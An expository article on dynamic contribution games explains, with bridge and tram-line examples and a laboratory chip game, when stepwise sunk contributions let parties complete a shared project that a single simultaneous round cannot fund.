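# Dynamic contribution games and stepwise commitment to joint projects

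## What is a dynamic contribution game, and why can a single round fail?

A dynamic contribution game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on other people's choices. Several parties contribute over time to a shared project that has most of its value, or any value at all, only once they have contributed enough. Each party can see the total grow, nobody can force anyone else to contribute, and contributions can't be taken back. Economists have used these models to study charity fund drives, open-source software and international treaties that take years to get enough ratifications. They mostly want to know when small, visible steps let the parties finish a project that would fail if everyone had to contribute at once.

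Two towns face each other across a river. A bridge would cost 10 million, both towns would use it, and neither has any authority over the other. If it has no tolls or traffic jams, the bridge is a public good by the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. Each town would therefore like to free ride, which means enjoying a public good while others bear its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this temptation to three conditions: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A dynamic game changes the third condition, because towns that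 see each other's payments can respond to them.

The same entry also counts restraint as a contribution, as when countries limit their pollution. The arithmetic below is the same whether people contribute money or restraint.

### The payoffs

Every payment toward the bridge is a sunk contribution, meaning that the town that makes it cannot recover it, whether or not the bridge ever opens. The completion point, X*, is the total that the towns must pay before the project counts as finished, here 10 (all figures are in millions). X is the total they have paid so far. Until X reaches X*, each unit that either town pays gives each of them a marginal benefit, λ. Here λ is 0.6, assuming the early money buys embankments and a landing stage that people on both banks can use. When X reaches 10, the bridge opens and each town receives an extra benefit, b, called the completion jump, which is 1 in this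 example.

A player who has paid x in all then ends up with

- λX − x, if the total X is still below X*;
- V − x, where V = λX* + b, once the total reaches X*.

Contributions beyond X* bring no further benefit. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) uses this payoff as a simplified version of the model in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000).

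The problem is interesting under the assumption that X* is larger than V but smaller than the sum of everybody's V. For the bridge, V is 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7 for each town, so X* = 10 lies between 7 and the two towns' total of 14. Neither town will pay for the whole bridge, since it would spend 10 to get 7, but together they would spend 10 to get 14.

### One round

Suppose now that the towns decide once, at the same moment, each without seeing what the other does. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. To find one, fix what the other town pays and call the amount still missing g. A town that fills the gap ends up with λX* + b − g. A town that pays nothing ends up with λ(X* − g). Paying part of the gap is worse than paying nothing, because each unit costs 1 and returns only λ. So the town fills the gap if

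λX* + b − g ≥ λ(X* − g), which simplifies to g ≤ b / (1 − λ).

The right-hand side is the critical contribution, c*, which is the most that a player would contribute alone and immediately to finish the project. A player loses 1 − λ on each unit it contributes, after counting its own share of the benefit, and only the jump can make up for that loss. For the bridge, c* is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

Completing the bridge in a single round is an equilibrium if and only if the towns' critical contributions add up to at least X*. In any equilibrium where the bridge opens, the payments add up to exactly X*, because no town pays more than is needed. Each town therefore pays the gap left by the other, and it will do so only if that gap is no larger than its critical contribution c*. Conversely, if the critical contributions add up to at least X*, any split of X* in which no town pays more than c* is an equilibrium.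 Here they add up to 5, half the cost of the bridge, so the towns build nothing. An even split would have left each town 2 better off, but a town that backs out of it saves 5 and loses only 4 (3 in partial benefits and the jump of 1).

Duffy and colleagues built a three-player version for the laboratory. Each player starts with 6 chips, worth 10 cents each if kept. Each chip in the group account pays every player 5 cents, up to 11 chips, and an account with 12 or more pays every player 70 cents in total. So λ is 0.5, the jump b is one chip (10 cents), and c* is 2. Three players who will each contribute at most 2 chips cannot reach 12. If all three contribute 4, each earns 90 cents, compared with 60 if everyone keeps everything. But a player who contributes nothing while the other two contribute 4 each earns 100. The jump would have to be at least 20 cents for a single round to support completion.

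The severity of the one-round problem depends on the size of that jump. The table shows one town's payoff when each town must pay either half the cost of the bridge or nothing.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns pay 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the other town pays | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this town pays | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no jump, this is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The critical contribution is zero. A town loses 0.4 on every unit it pays, so paying nothing is best even if the towns can choose any amount.

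With b = 3 the towns face a coordination game instead. Each town does better to pay its half if the other does (4 against 3), and to pay nothing if the other pays nothing. There is therefore a good equilibrium, in which the bridge is built, and a bad one, in which neither town pays. Which of them occurs depends on what each town expects. The bad equilibrium always exists under the earlier assumption that V < X*, because this is equivalent to c* < X*, and a player who expects nothing from the others will not pay the whole amount alone. Since c* is now 7.5, any split in which each town pays between 2.5 and 7.5 can be a good equilibrium, so the towns may disagree about the split even when both want the bridge.

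The middle column needs a qualification. In the half-or-nothing table, b = 1 gives a prisoners' dilemma, but if the towns can choose any amount, paying nothing is not always best. If one town paid 8, the other would gain by adding the last 2. Building nothing is still the only equilibrium, since neither town would pay the 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that a free-rider problem does not have to be a prisoners' dilemma, because contributing may be worthwhile at some levels of contribution by others.

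The one-round result depends heavily on the benefits of a partly finished project, which textbook accounts can obscure. Suppose that an unfinished bridge is worth nothing, so that λ = 0, and the finished bridge is still worth 7 to each town. All the value then comes from the jump at completion, so c* equals V and the critical contributions add up to 14. Completion is now an equilibrium of the one-round game, as it is for any all-or-nothing project that is worth its cost, because the sum of the Vs exceeds X* by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless presents an all-or-nothing example as a prisoners' dilemma, in which two people each value a good at 100 and it costs 150. The dilemma arises there because a lone contributor has to buy the whole good, at a loss of 50, while the other person enjoys it free. If each could pay only a share of 75, one person's refusal would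 stop the project, so refusing would gain that person nothing.

David Hume made a similar point in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage that the entry on free riding quotes. He thought two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. The condition on critical contributions supports the first claim, provided that a half-drained meadow is of little use. It does not support the second, because adding players with the same stakes to a project of the same cost only increases the sum of critical contributions. But the equilibrium then needs a thousand payments that add up exactly to the cost, with every payer convinced that the project depends on theirs, so Hume's doubt seems the better guide for large groups.

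### More rounds: a tether, or more people to lean on

In a dynamic version, the towns can pay in instalments and see the total raised so far between payments. Delay now makes the bridge worth less to them. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later. If δ is 0.9 per year, a bridge worth 7 on opening day is worth 6.3 a year before it opens and about 5.7 two years before.

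Players can also threaten each other, but not all threats are credible. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating from their strategy, whatever has happened so far, so players would carry out every threat they make. Suppose the towns have already paid 9 when one of them misses an instalment. A threat that both will now leave the last million unpaid is not credible, because if the other town pays nothing, a town that puts in the million spends 1 and gets 1.6, including the jump. If the towns have paid only 2, the same threat is credible, because a town that carried on alone would spend another 8 to get 5.8.

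Some models rule out punishment altogether. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a narrower kind of subgame-perfect equilibrium, behaviour depends only on the current state, such as the amount still needed. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, informally describe a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. With 6 million in the fund, the towns behave the same way from then on whether each has paid 3 million or one has paid all 6 million, so neither can hold a missed instalment against the other. Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, conclude that players cannot punish each other, so any remaining cooperation has to come from the incentives the project itself provides.

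The best-known argument that being able to pay in several rounds helps is older than any of these models. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does the same. Whoever pays first tempts the other to cheat, and because both can foresee this, they may never reach agreement. Schelling's remedy was to divide the million into a series of small contributions. Each party can then test the other's good faith cheaply and stop when the other stops, so that "no one ever need risk more than one small contribution at a time". In the river example, a town that pays its full 5 and gets nothing in return is 2 worse off. If it pays in ten equal instalments and gets nothing in return for the first, it can stop there and lose only 0.2.

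That passage combines two separate ideas, one about learning and the other about leverage. Just before the Red Cross example, Schelling recommends small practice bargains to parties who are unsure whether the other sees the long-term value of good faith. Instalments also give each party leverage, even if they know each other perfectly, because each has something to lose by cheating as long as instalments remain. Schelling thought dividing a threat into smaller ones helped in the same way. A donor who vows to end an aid programme over misused funds may not be believed, but a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is more credible because the donor loses less by carrying it out.

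The leverage argument fails if there is no completion jump and both towns know that the tenth instalment is the last. In the tenth round, neither town has future cooperation to protect, and half a million returns only 0.3 million to the town that pays it, so neither pays. Paying in the ninth round therefore earns no reward in the tenth, so neither pays then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Duffy and colleagues accordingly treat zero contributions as the only equilibrium outcome without a jump, whether the game has four rounds or one. With a jump, the town that makes the last contribution can get back at least as much as it pays, and Marx and Matthews showed that with enough rounds, players may then complete a project that they could not complete in one.

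Instalments can also encourage free riding, because each party can wait for the others' later payments. A town that skips this year's payment may expect the other to make up some of the difference next year. In *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) found this effect in a game with no end date, where contributions accumulate and yield a steady stream of benefits. Free riding got worse when players could adjust their contributions to the observed total, because they could then rely on others' future contributions as well as their current ones. The visibility that Schelling's tether depends on therefore increases free riding in this model.

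Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, call time "both a curse and a blessing" because it lets people put off contributing but also lets them coordinate and learn whether a goal is within reach. They read the research since Schelling as showing that procrastination delays projects more often than it prevents them, and that even the delay tends to vanish when players are very patient and have long horizons. But nearly all of that research assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. In their own model, each person's cost of joining is private, so people cannot tell whether a slow start means that others are stalling or that they will never join. When success takes more than one volunteer, there is always some chance that participation permanently stops short of the goal.

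Part of the disagreement is due to when the benefits arrive. Georgiadis and Powell study a project that yields benefits only on completion, and they allow no punishment. In their main equilibrium, players work harder as the project nears completion, so effort today leads the others to contribute more tomorrow. In Fershtman and Nitzan's model, where the benefits arrive in a steady stream, one player's contribution instead takes the place of another's. Players in Georgiadis and Powell's model still do less than would be best for the group, and the project finishes late. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) finds that, even with a payoff at the end, partners who take turns making sunk contributions can leave a worthwhile project unfinished.

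## Why do partners who take turns leave worthwhile projects unfinished?

Partners who take turns may leave a project unfinished even though they could have completed it in a single round. Suppose a project costs 100 and gives two partners, A and B, 60 each, but only once it is complete. As with the all-or-nothing bridge, the partners can complete it in one simultaneous round, for instance by paying 50 each. Admati and Perry studied what happens when the partners must alternate instead, with no limit on the number of turns.

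In the game, A may contribute in odd-numbered periods and B in even-numbered ones. Each partner sees everything the other has contributed, and contributions cannot be recovered. When the total reaches X*, each partner receives V and the game ends. There is no deadline and no enforceable contract. Contributing an amount z in one turn costs the contributor w(z), where w is strictly convex, so each further unit contributed in the same turn costs more than the one before. This assumption suits effort better than money, since the tenth hour of work in a day is usually harder than the first.

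Partners who follow the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium path may abandon a project whose benefits exceed its costs. Admati and Perry found no such failure in a version where partners pay only if their commitments cover the whole cost.

### Working back from the last payment

The all-or-nothing payoff gives the game a definite last step, and Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, points out that this is what makes it possible to solve the game backwards. So start near the end, with a small amount R missing and A to move. If A pays it, A ends up with V − w(R). If A pays nothing, the best A can hope for is that B completes the project next period, which is worth δV to A today. A therefore pays whenever w(R) is less than (1 − δ)V, the cost to A of one period's delay. The most that a partner will pay to complete the project, when it expects the other to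 do so next period, is R₁, where

w(R₁) = (1 − δ)V.

Both partners know that whoever faces a gap smaller than R₁ will close it.

Now suppose the gap is a little larger, R₁ + z. If A closes all of it, A's payoff is V − w(R₁ + z). If A contributes only z and leaves R₁ for B, A's payoff is δV − w(z). Because w is strictly convex, contributing R₁ + z at once costs more than contributing the two parts in separate turns, so w(R₁ + z) − w(z) is greater than w(R₁), which equals (1 − δ)V. Finishing now would therefore add more to A's cost than A loses by waiting one period for B to finish, so A leaves the last part to B.

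A also has the option of paying nothing and letting B go first. The comparison is

- pay z now, and B completes the project next period: δV − w(z);
- wait, so that B pays z next period and A makes the final payment the period after: δ²(V − w(R₁)), which equals δ³V.

A pays if w(z) is at most δV − δ³V, so the largest payment A will make is R₂, where w(R₂) = δ(1 − δ²)V. Waiting hurts A because the project is completed one period later and A, instead of B, has to make the final payment.

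With three payments left, A again chooses between paying now and swapping places with B. If A pays, B pays R₂ next, and A completes the project the period after. Leaving aside the cost of today's payment, that is worth δ³V to A. If A waits, B makes the payment that A declined to make, A then has to pay R₂, and B completes the project. That is worth δ²(δV − w(R₂)), or δ⁵V. So A will bear a cost of up to δ³(1 − δ²)V. Each step further from the end multiplies the figure by another δ², and the general rule, with k counting payments back from the last, is

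w(Rₖ) = δ^(2k−3) (1 − δ²)V, for k = 2, 3, 4, ...

We can find a project's equilibrium path by subtracting R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on from X* until the remainder is smaller than the next R. The first payer pays that remainder, and the partners then take turns paying the subtracted amounts in reverse order, ending with R₁. If X* is larger than the sum of every R in the sequence, nobody pays anything.

### The same project with two cost functions

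Let V be 60, X* be 100 and δ be 0.9, and suppose first that a payment of z simply costs z. This is the limiting case in which the cost function has no curvature at all. The largest payments, counting back from the end, are 6, 10.26, 8.31, 6.73, 5.45 and so on, shrinking towards zero. Their sum is

(1 − δ)V + (δ − δ³)V + (δ³ − δ⁵)V + ... = V.

The middle terms cancel, so the partners can raise at most 60, which is as much as one of them would have been willing to pay alone. The project costs 100, so neither partner starts, although it would bring them 120 between them. Greater patience doesn't help, because the limit is V whatever the value of δ. In this equilibrium, a partner pays only to avoid the loss from delay, and even endless delay can't cost it more than the 60 it hopes to receive.

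If w(z) = z²/50 instead, the partners complete the project in six periods. Paying the whole 100 in one turn would cost 200, far more than the project is worth, but small payments cost little.

| Period | Payer | Payment | Cost to the payer | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.79 | 0.46 | 95.21 |
| 2 | B | 16.51 | 5.45 | 78.70 |
| 3 | A | 18.35 | 6.73 | 60.35 |
| 4 | B | 20.38 | 8.31 | 39.97 |
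| 5 | A | 22.65 | 10.26 | 17.32 |
| 6 | B | 17.32 | 6.00 | 0 |

The first payment is small because it covers only what the later payments leave over. Payments then grow because a partner loses more by delaying as the benefit comes nearer. The last payment is smaller than the one before it because a partner who puts it off loses a period but doesn't have to take over any payment from the other.

From the second period on, the costs in the table equal the largest payments in the linear case, so the partners are no more willing to make sacrifices than before. A cost of 6 now produces 17.32 units of progress instead of 6 because small contributions cost less per unit. Matthews notes in a footnote that a strictly convex cost gives people a reason to contribute gradually that has nothing to do with incentives. Even a person working alone would spread the effort out. The gradual path in Admati and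 Perry's model is therefore weak evidence about whether small steps help or hinder trust between partners.

The partners take six periods to complete the project. A planner who chose the payments to maximize their joint payoff, but still had to let them take turns, would complete it in five, for a joint payoff of 46.7 as valued in the first period. The partners get 43.7 (22.8 for A and 20.9 for B), about 6 per cent less. If the planner could have both partners pay in every period, the project would take three periods and the joint payoff would be 67.3.

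Larger projects show the same pattern. With this cost function, the partners can complete any project smaller than about 243.8. The largest project worth doing under alternation is just under 245, so free riding prevents almost none of the worthwhile ones. If both partners could contribute in every period, projects of up to about 346 would be worth doing. Most of the loss here comes from leaving one partner idle in each period, which halves the opportunities to make small, low-cost contributions. The model produces the failure it is known for, in which partners walk away from a project worth 120 that costs 100, only when cost is close to proportional to the amount contributed.

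### Straight-line costs, deadlines and open turns

In their 2000 article, Marx and Matthews changed the assumptions of this game to see which ones the bad result depends on. They first made cost exactly proportional to the payment. The equilibrium with the ceiling of 60 still exists in that case, but if δ is greater than (X* − V)/V, there is also an equilibrium in which the partners complete the project. The example meets this condition, since δ is 0.9 and (X* − V)/V is 40/60, or two thirds.

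*Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) gives the strategies behind this second equilibrium. One partner, say B, is the finisher, who pays the whole remaining gap if it is 60 or less and otherwise pays nothing. A closes the gap if it is 6 or less, pays just enough to bring it down to 60 if it is more than 60, and otherwise waits. On the equilibrium path, A pays 40 in the first period and B pays 60 in the second. A's payoff is 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14, and B's is zero.

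B pays 60 to receive 60 because B gains nothing by refusing, as A will go on waiting. A is right to wait, because B will pay. Each partner's conduct is reasonable given the other's, and the roles could be reversed. A could also pay slightly more than 40 so that B gains a little by finishing. The arrangement can support any project that costs up to δV + V, or 114 here, so the partners still miss projects that cost between 114 and 120.

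This equilibrium disappears if the cost function is even slightly convex. With a gap of 60, B could also pay 54 and leave 6 for A, who would rather close so small a gap than wait another period. If cost is proportional, B is indifferent, because paying 6 less saves exactly what a period's delay costs. If cost is strictly convex, splitting the payment is cheaper, so B strictly prefers to leave the last 6 to A. A can then no longer rely on B to finish, and so has no reason to put in 40. The partners return to Admati and Perry's path, with a ceiling close to 60 if the curvature is slight.

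The good equilibrium therefore depends on a linear cost function, but the bad one is fragile too. *Collaboration between and within groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2026) describes a 2003 result by Compte and Jehiel, who kept cost proportional but let one partner value the project more than the other. In equilibrium, each partner then makes one large payment instead of paying gradually, and sufficiently patient partners complete any project worth its cost. Iaryczower and colleagues conclude that the gradual equilibrium does not seem robust to differences in what the partners stand to gain.

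A deadline makes a larger difference. Marx and Matthews found that if the number of turns is finite and cost is close to linear, every equilibrium completes the project. For example, when cost is proportional and only two turns remain, A's and then B's, B has nobody left to wait for. Without a deadline, B would close a gap of more than 6 only if A was certain not to close it, but on the last turn B will contribute up to 60 because otherwise B gets nothing. Knowing this, A contributes 40 and leaves the rest to B.

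The resulting split is very uneven. As in the equilibrium with a finisher, A gets 14 and B gets nothing, and Marx and Matthews found in general that the second-to-last mover takes nearly all the surplus. The partner who moves last has the weaker position, because A can leave B so much to pay that finishing is only just worthwhile. The deadline also has to be final. If the partners could count on another turn after missing it, B would no longer be the last to pay and could again hope that A would finish.

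A deadline does not help every kind of project, either. With w(z) = z²/50 and only two turns, A would have to contribute 45.2 at a cost of 40.9 and would end up with 13.1, while B would again get nothing. Both would be better off without the deadline, when A would get 22.8 and B 20.9. Where large contributions are disproportionately costly, a tight deadline rules out the small, low-cost contributions that made the project attractive.

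Marx and Matthews also dropped the rule that only one partner may pay in a period. When both may pay in any period, there are equilibria in which they complete the project. In a simple example with proportional or nearly proportional costs, each partner is responsible for 50 and immediately pays whatever it still owes. Under alternation, B could gain by paying only 44, because A would cover the missing 6 on its turn to avoid losing a period. But when B can also pay in that period, A can leave the 6 to B without further delay. B then ends up with about 4.6, instead of the 10 it would have had by paying the full 50 at the start.

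This comparison seems missing from the usual short summary of Admati and Perry, in which sunk payments and small steps lead to failure.

Partners who take turns can leave worthwhile projects unfinished because they are forced to alternate and have no deadline. Each can leave a remainder, and the other must either pay it or accept a period's delay. In the version where both may pay in the same period, the partners can finish, even though payments are still sunk and steps can still be arbitrarily small.

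### How far alternation is to blame

Projects can also go unfinished when turns are assigned at random. In the model of Iaryczower and colleagues, one person is picked at random in each period and may contribute, at a cost proportional to the contribution. The team consists of two groups, such as the junior and senior researchers in a laboratory, and the members of each group are identical. If each group has a single member, the result resembles Compte and Jehiel's. The two people complete the project in at most two contributions, and when they are very patient they complete practically everything worth completing.

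With more people in each group, some worthwhile projects fail however patient everyone is. For two groups of two, with nearly equal stakes and equal chances of being picked, the paper's formulas imply that, as patience grows, the most expensive project the four will complete costs about 4/3 of one member's benefit. Together they would gain four times that benefit, so they leave unfinished any worthwhile project that costs more than about a third of their combined gain. A member who holds back can hope that the next chance to contribute goes to a colleague in the same group or to someone in the other group.

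This pessimism arises partly because Iaryczower and colleagues consider only equilibria in which members of the same group all behave alike. That excludes arrangements in which one of two identical people finishes the project while the other waits, and such an arrangement got the project finished in the linear version of Admati and Perry's game. The restriction is reasonable for a large group of strangers, who have no obvious way to assign the roles, but less so for two partners who know each other.

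Letting all partners contribute at once does not guarantee success either. In the model of Georgiadis and Powell, all partners can work at every moment, the cost of effort is convex, and effort depends smoothly on total progress alone. If Q is the size of the project and r is the partners' discount rate, two partners can complete the project in equilibrium when rQ² is less than 6V, but it is worth completing whenever rQ² is less than 8V. The largest project they can complete is therefore about 87 per cent as large as the largest one worth doing. If rQ² lies between 2V and 6V, there is a second equilibrium in which neither partner ever starts, because neither would carry out the whole project alone.

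In the example with shares of 50, each partner's next contribution depended on how much that partner still owed, so a partner who fell short still had to make up the difference. When effort depends only on the total, the partners share the work of making up any shortfall. Open turns make completion possible, but the partners still need a way to track who owes what.

The order of moves matters so much in these games partly because the benefit arrives all at once. Matthews studies an all-or-nothing project in which partners with unequal stakes take turns contributing. If they do not discount the future, they can reach any division of the cost in which neither pays more than the project is worth to them. If they discount it even slightly, they can reach only one division. He then considers projects whose value rises smoothly with the total, each unit adding a little less than the one before,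 and in which no player ever gains immediately by paying more. As the time between periods shrinks, the players can reach or come close to the same outcomes whether they take turns or pay simultaneously.

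## How can small steps complete a project that a single round cannot?

The two towns can pay for their bridge in two rounds, though they could not in one. Suppose each town plans to pay 3 million this year and 2 million next year, and will never pay again if the other falls short. Ignoring discounting for now, a town that keeps to the plan ends up with 7 − 5 = 2. A town that skips either payment ends up with less, 1.8. If it skips this year's payment, it gets only its benefit from the other town's 3, which is 0.6 × 3. If it pays this year and skips next year's payment, the total stops at 8 and it ends up with 0.6 × 8 − 3.

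The bridge still costs 10 and each town loses 0.4 on every unit it pays before completion, so only the timetable has changed. Marx and Matthews worked out when players will follow such a timetable in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*. In their model, any player may pay any amount in any round, up to a final round if there is one. Players choose at the same time and then see the new total. Costs are proportional to payments, so the only reason to pay gradually is to influence what the others do. In Admati and Perry's main case, paying in small amounts was also cheaper.

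Each unit paid toward the project gives a player a stream of benefits, worth λ in total as of the round of payment. Completing the project starts an additional stream, worth b to the player as of the round of completion. A player's net gain from each round's payments is λ times everyone's combined payments minus the player's own payment. The player's payoff is the sum of these net gains and b, each discounted back to the start from its own round.

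Players keep to the timetable because of the threat of a stop-for-good punishment, in which everyone stops contributing forever once the total falls short of the plan. Matthews points out that players in these games have no harsher punishment, because they cannot take back what they have already contributed. If this threat cannot keep everyone to a timetable, no other threat can. For now, we assume that the players would carry it out.

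### Why splitting a payment helps

Take a player whose next scheduled payment is g. By skipping it, the player saves g but loses its own benefit from that payment, λg, so the net saving is (1 − λ)g. The others then stop, and the player forfeits whatever it would have gained from the rest of the plan. Call today's value of that future F. The player keeps paying if

(1 − λ)g ≤ F.

F is the player's benefit from the others' later payments, minus the net cost of its own later payments, plus the completion jump, all discounted to today. Paying part of g is never better for the player than paying nothing, because any shortfall ends the cooperation and each unit paid still has a net cost of 1 − λ.

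In the one-round version of the bridge, a town that skips its payment of 5 saves a net 2 and loses only the jump, which is worth 1. In the two-year version, a town that skips its first payment of 3 saves a net 1.2. It loses the jump of 1 and the 1.2 it would have gained from the other town's second payment, but avoids a net cost of 0.8 on its own second payment, so F is 1.4. Splitting the payment reduces the gain from skipping from 2 to 1.2, because the town can withhold only one instalment before the other town notices. It also raises the loss from 1 to 1.4, because some of the other town's money is still to come.

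A town weakens its position if it pays too much too early. Suppose one town pays its full 5 in the first year and the other pays only 2. The first town has nothing left to withhold, and the second still has 3 to pay. Paying those 3 would cost the second town a net 1.2, more than the jump of 1 it would gain, so it stops. Matthews uses the term "strategic gradualism" for cases like this, where contributions have to rise slowly because players lose the power to punish as their sunk contributions grow.

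The same thing happens in a 2004 model by Compte and Jehiel, which Duffy and colleagues summarise. One player at a time decides whether to add to a fund or end the game, and each contribution raises what the other player would get if the game ended there. If a player gives too much, the other is content to end the game, so each contribution has an upper limit.

### Finding the largest possible steps

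The condition above allows the largest possible steps to be worked out from the end. In the round that completes the project, F is just b. The most that a player will pay in that round is therefore

c(0) = b / (1 − λ),

which is the critical contribution c* from the one-round game. The number in brackets counts the rounds still to come.

Now consider the round before the last, and suppose that everybody will pay the full c(0) in the last round. A player gains nothing on balance from its own payment of c(0), since the jump only just covers the net cost. It would do equally well by paying nothing and enjoying the benefit from the others' payments. In the round before, the future is therefore worth only λ times the others' last payments, discounted by one round. This gives (1 − λ)c(1) = δλ × (the others' c(0)).

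The reasoning repeats itself at every earlier round. If the next step is as large as it can be, a player is indifferent between taking it and quitting at that point. Deciding whether to stay in today is therefore the same as deciding whether to quit today or a round later, and quitting later brings in one more round of the others' payments. The general rule is

c(k) = δ [λ / (1 − λ)] × (the sum of the others' c(k − 1)).

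With n identical players, each step back towards the start multiplies the largest payment by the same ratio,

q = δ(n − 1)λ / (1 − λ).

Suppose the towns now plan a tram line that costs 100 million. Both can use each stretch as it opens, so λ is again 0.6. The finished line connects to the main railway, which brings each town an extra 4 million. Each town's V is then 64, and X* lies between 64 and 128, as the standard assumption requires. Neither town minds waiting, so δ is 1.

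If both towns paid 50 at once, each would end up with 64 − 50 = 14, but a town that paid nothing while the other paid 50 would get 30. In a timetable that works, the last step can be at most 4 / 0.4 = 10. The ratio q is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the steps before it, counting backward, can be at most 15, 22.5 and 33.75. The last three steps, 22.5, 15 and 10, add up to 47.5. To reach 50, each town has to pay another 2.5 in the first step, which is well within the limit of 33.75.

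| Round | Each town pays | A town's own payments before this round | Final total if it skips | Its payoff if it skips | Its payoff if it pays and continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 65 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 14 | 14 |

In the third round, for example, a town that skips has already paid 25. The other town has also paid 25 and now adds 15, so the total stops at 65 and the town that skipped gets 0.6 × 65 − 25 = 14. No departure from the plan yields more than 14. With three rounds, the largest steps the towns could sustain would raise only 95 of the 100 needed.

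From the second round on, these steps are so large that each town is only just willing to pay. Such steps are useful for finding out what is possible, but a treasurer would want some margin. The towns can get one in the same four rounds if each pays 14, 16, 12 and 8. A town that skips a payment then gets 8.4, 12.4, 13.2 or 13.2, depending on the round, while a town that carries on still gets 14. With a fifth round, the towns could make the opening step smaller by paying 4, 10, 16, 12 and 8, without reducing the margin in any of the last three rounds.

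Equal steps can work too. In the three-player chip game that Duffy and colleagues designed, completion is impossible in a single round, but with four rounds each player can put in one chip per round. A player who follows this plan earns 90 cents, while one who drops out in the first, second, third or fourth round earns 70, 75, 80 or 85. Dropping out later earns more because less of the others' money remains to be lost, but it always earns less than finishing. Two rounds would be enough in theory, with two chips from each player in each round, but a player would then lose nothing by withholding the last two.

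### Why steps sometimes shrink and sometimes grow

After the small opening payment, the tram payments shrink towards the end because q is 1.5, which lets each town pay up to 1.5 times as much in one round as in the next. If q is less than 1, the largest possible steps grow towards the end instead.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and the rail connection is worth 12 to each town. The last step can then be 12 / 0.6 = 20, and with δ still at 1, q is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. Over five rounds, each town can pay 1.85, 5.93, 8.89, 13.33 and 20. Skipping a unit now saves a town 0.6, while each unit the other town pays in the next round brings it only 0.4, so each step has to be smaller than the next.

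When players are fully patient, q is greater than 1 exactly when nλ is greater than 1. In the first tram example, a unit of spending is worth 1.2 to the two towns together even if they never finish, so each town loses something valuable if the other stops paying. In the second, a unit is worth only 0.8 and the project is worthwhile only because of the rail connection, so the towns can risk very little until they are close to completing it.

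A q below 1 also puts a ceiling on what the players can raise. However many rounds they have, one player's steps never add up to more than c(0) / (1 − q). With δ equal to 1, the ceiling for all n players together is nb / (1 − nλ). A project is worth its cost to the group if X* is less than n(λX* + b), or equivalently, if X* is less than nb / (1 − nλ). So the ceiling rules out only projects that are not worth doing. If there is some jump and enough rounds, identical and fully patient players can complete every worthwhile project. In the second tram example, the ceiling is 120.

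Steps add nothing when an unfinished project is worthless. If λ is zero, every c(k) before the last is also zero, because the others' intermediate payments bring a player no benefit that it could lose by quitting. Steps are also unnecessary in this case, since players who can agree on the shares can complete an all-or-nothing project in one round. When a partly built project does have benefits, they cause the one-round problem, but they also make stepwise payment work, because a player that quits loses its share of them.

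### What the completion jump does

The largest possible step at each stage is a multiple of c(0), which is proportional to the jump, b. If there is no jump and everybody knows which round is the last, c(0) is zero and so is every step before it. The ten instalments in Schelling's version of the bridge unravelled in the same way. A jump prevents this by giving the last payer a reason to pay even without a threat. In Compte and Jehiel's 2004 model, too, nobody contributes unless there is a jump.

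The jump can be very small. For the first tram line, if λ is 0.6 and the towns are fully patient, the number of rounds needed rises slowly as the jump shrinks.

| Completion jump for each town (millions) | Largest last payment by each town | Fewest rounds that complete the line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

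The last two rows are hard to take literally. A benefit of 10,000 to each town would support a project of 100 million, while a benefit of zero would support no project. With a benefit of 10,000, the plan depends on both towns being certain, 17 rounds in advance, that each will make a final payment of 25,000 for a gain it would hardly notice. Any doubt about that payment also gives the towns reason to doubt the one before it.

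The smallest possible payment in the chip game is one chip, which costs a player a net 5 cents before completion. Duffy and colleagues therefore calculate that a jump below 5 cents cannot support completion, even in four rounds. They set the jump at 10 cents, well above that threshold.

Many real projects have a jump in value at completion. Duffy and colleagues mention donations for homeless people, which do some good immediately but much more once they pay for a shelter, and a collection of paintings, which is worth more complete than the paintings are separately. Organisers can also create a jump. Some public radio stations promise to end their fund drive early if they reach the target, so listeners get their normal programmes back sooner. In the model, this raises b without changing λ.

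### When there is no jump and no last round

Without a jump, players can cooperate as long as another round always follows, but they can never finish the project. Whoever made the last contribution would lose 1 − λ on each unit and have no future cooperation to protect, so in equilibrium no one makes a last contribution.

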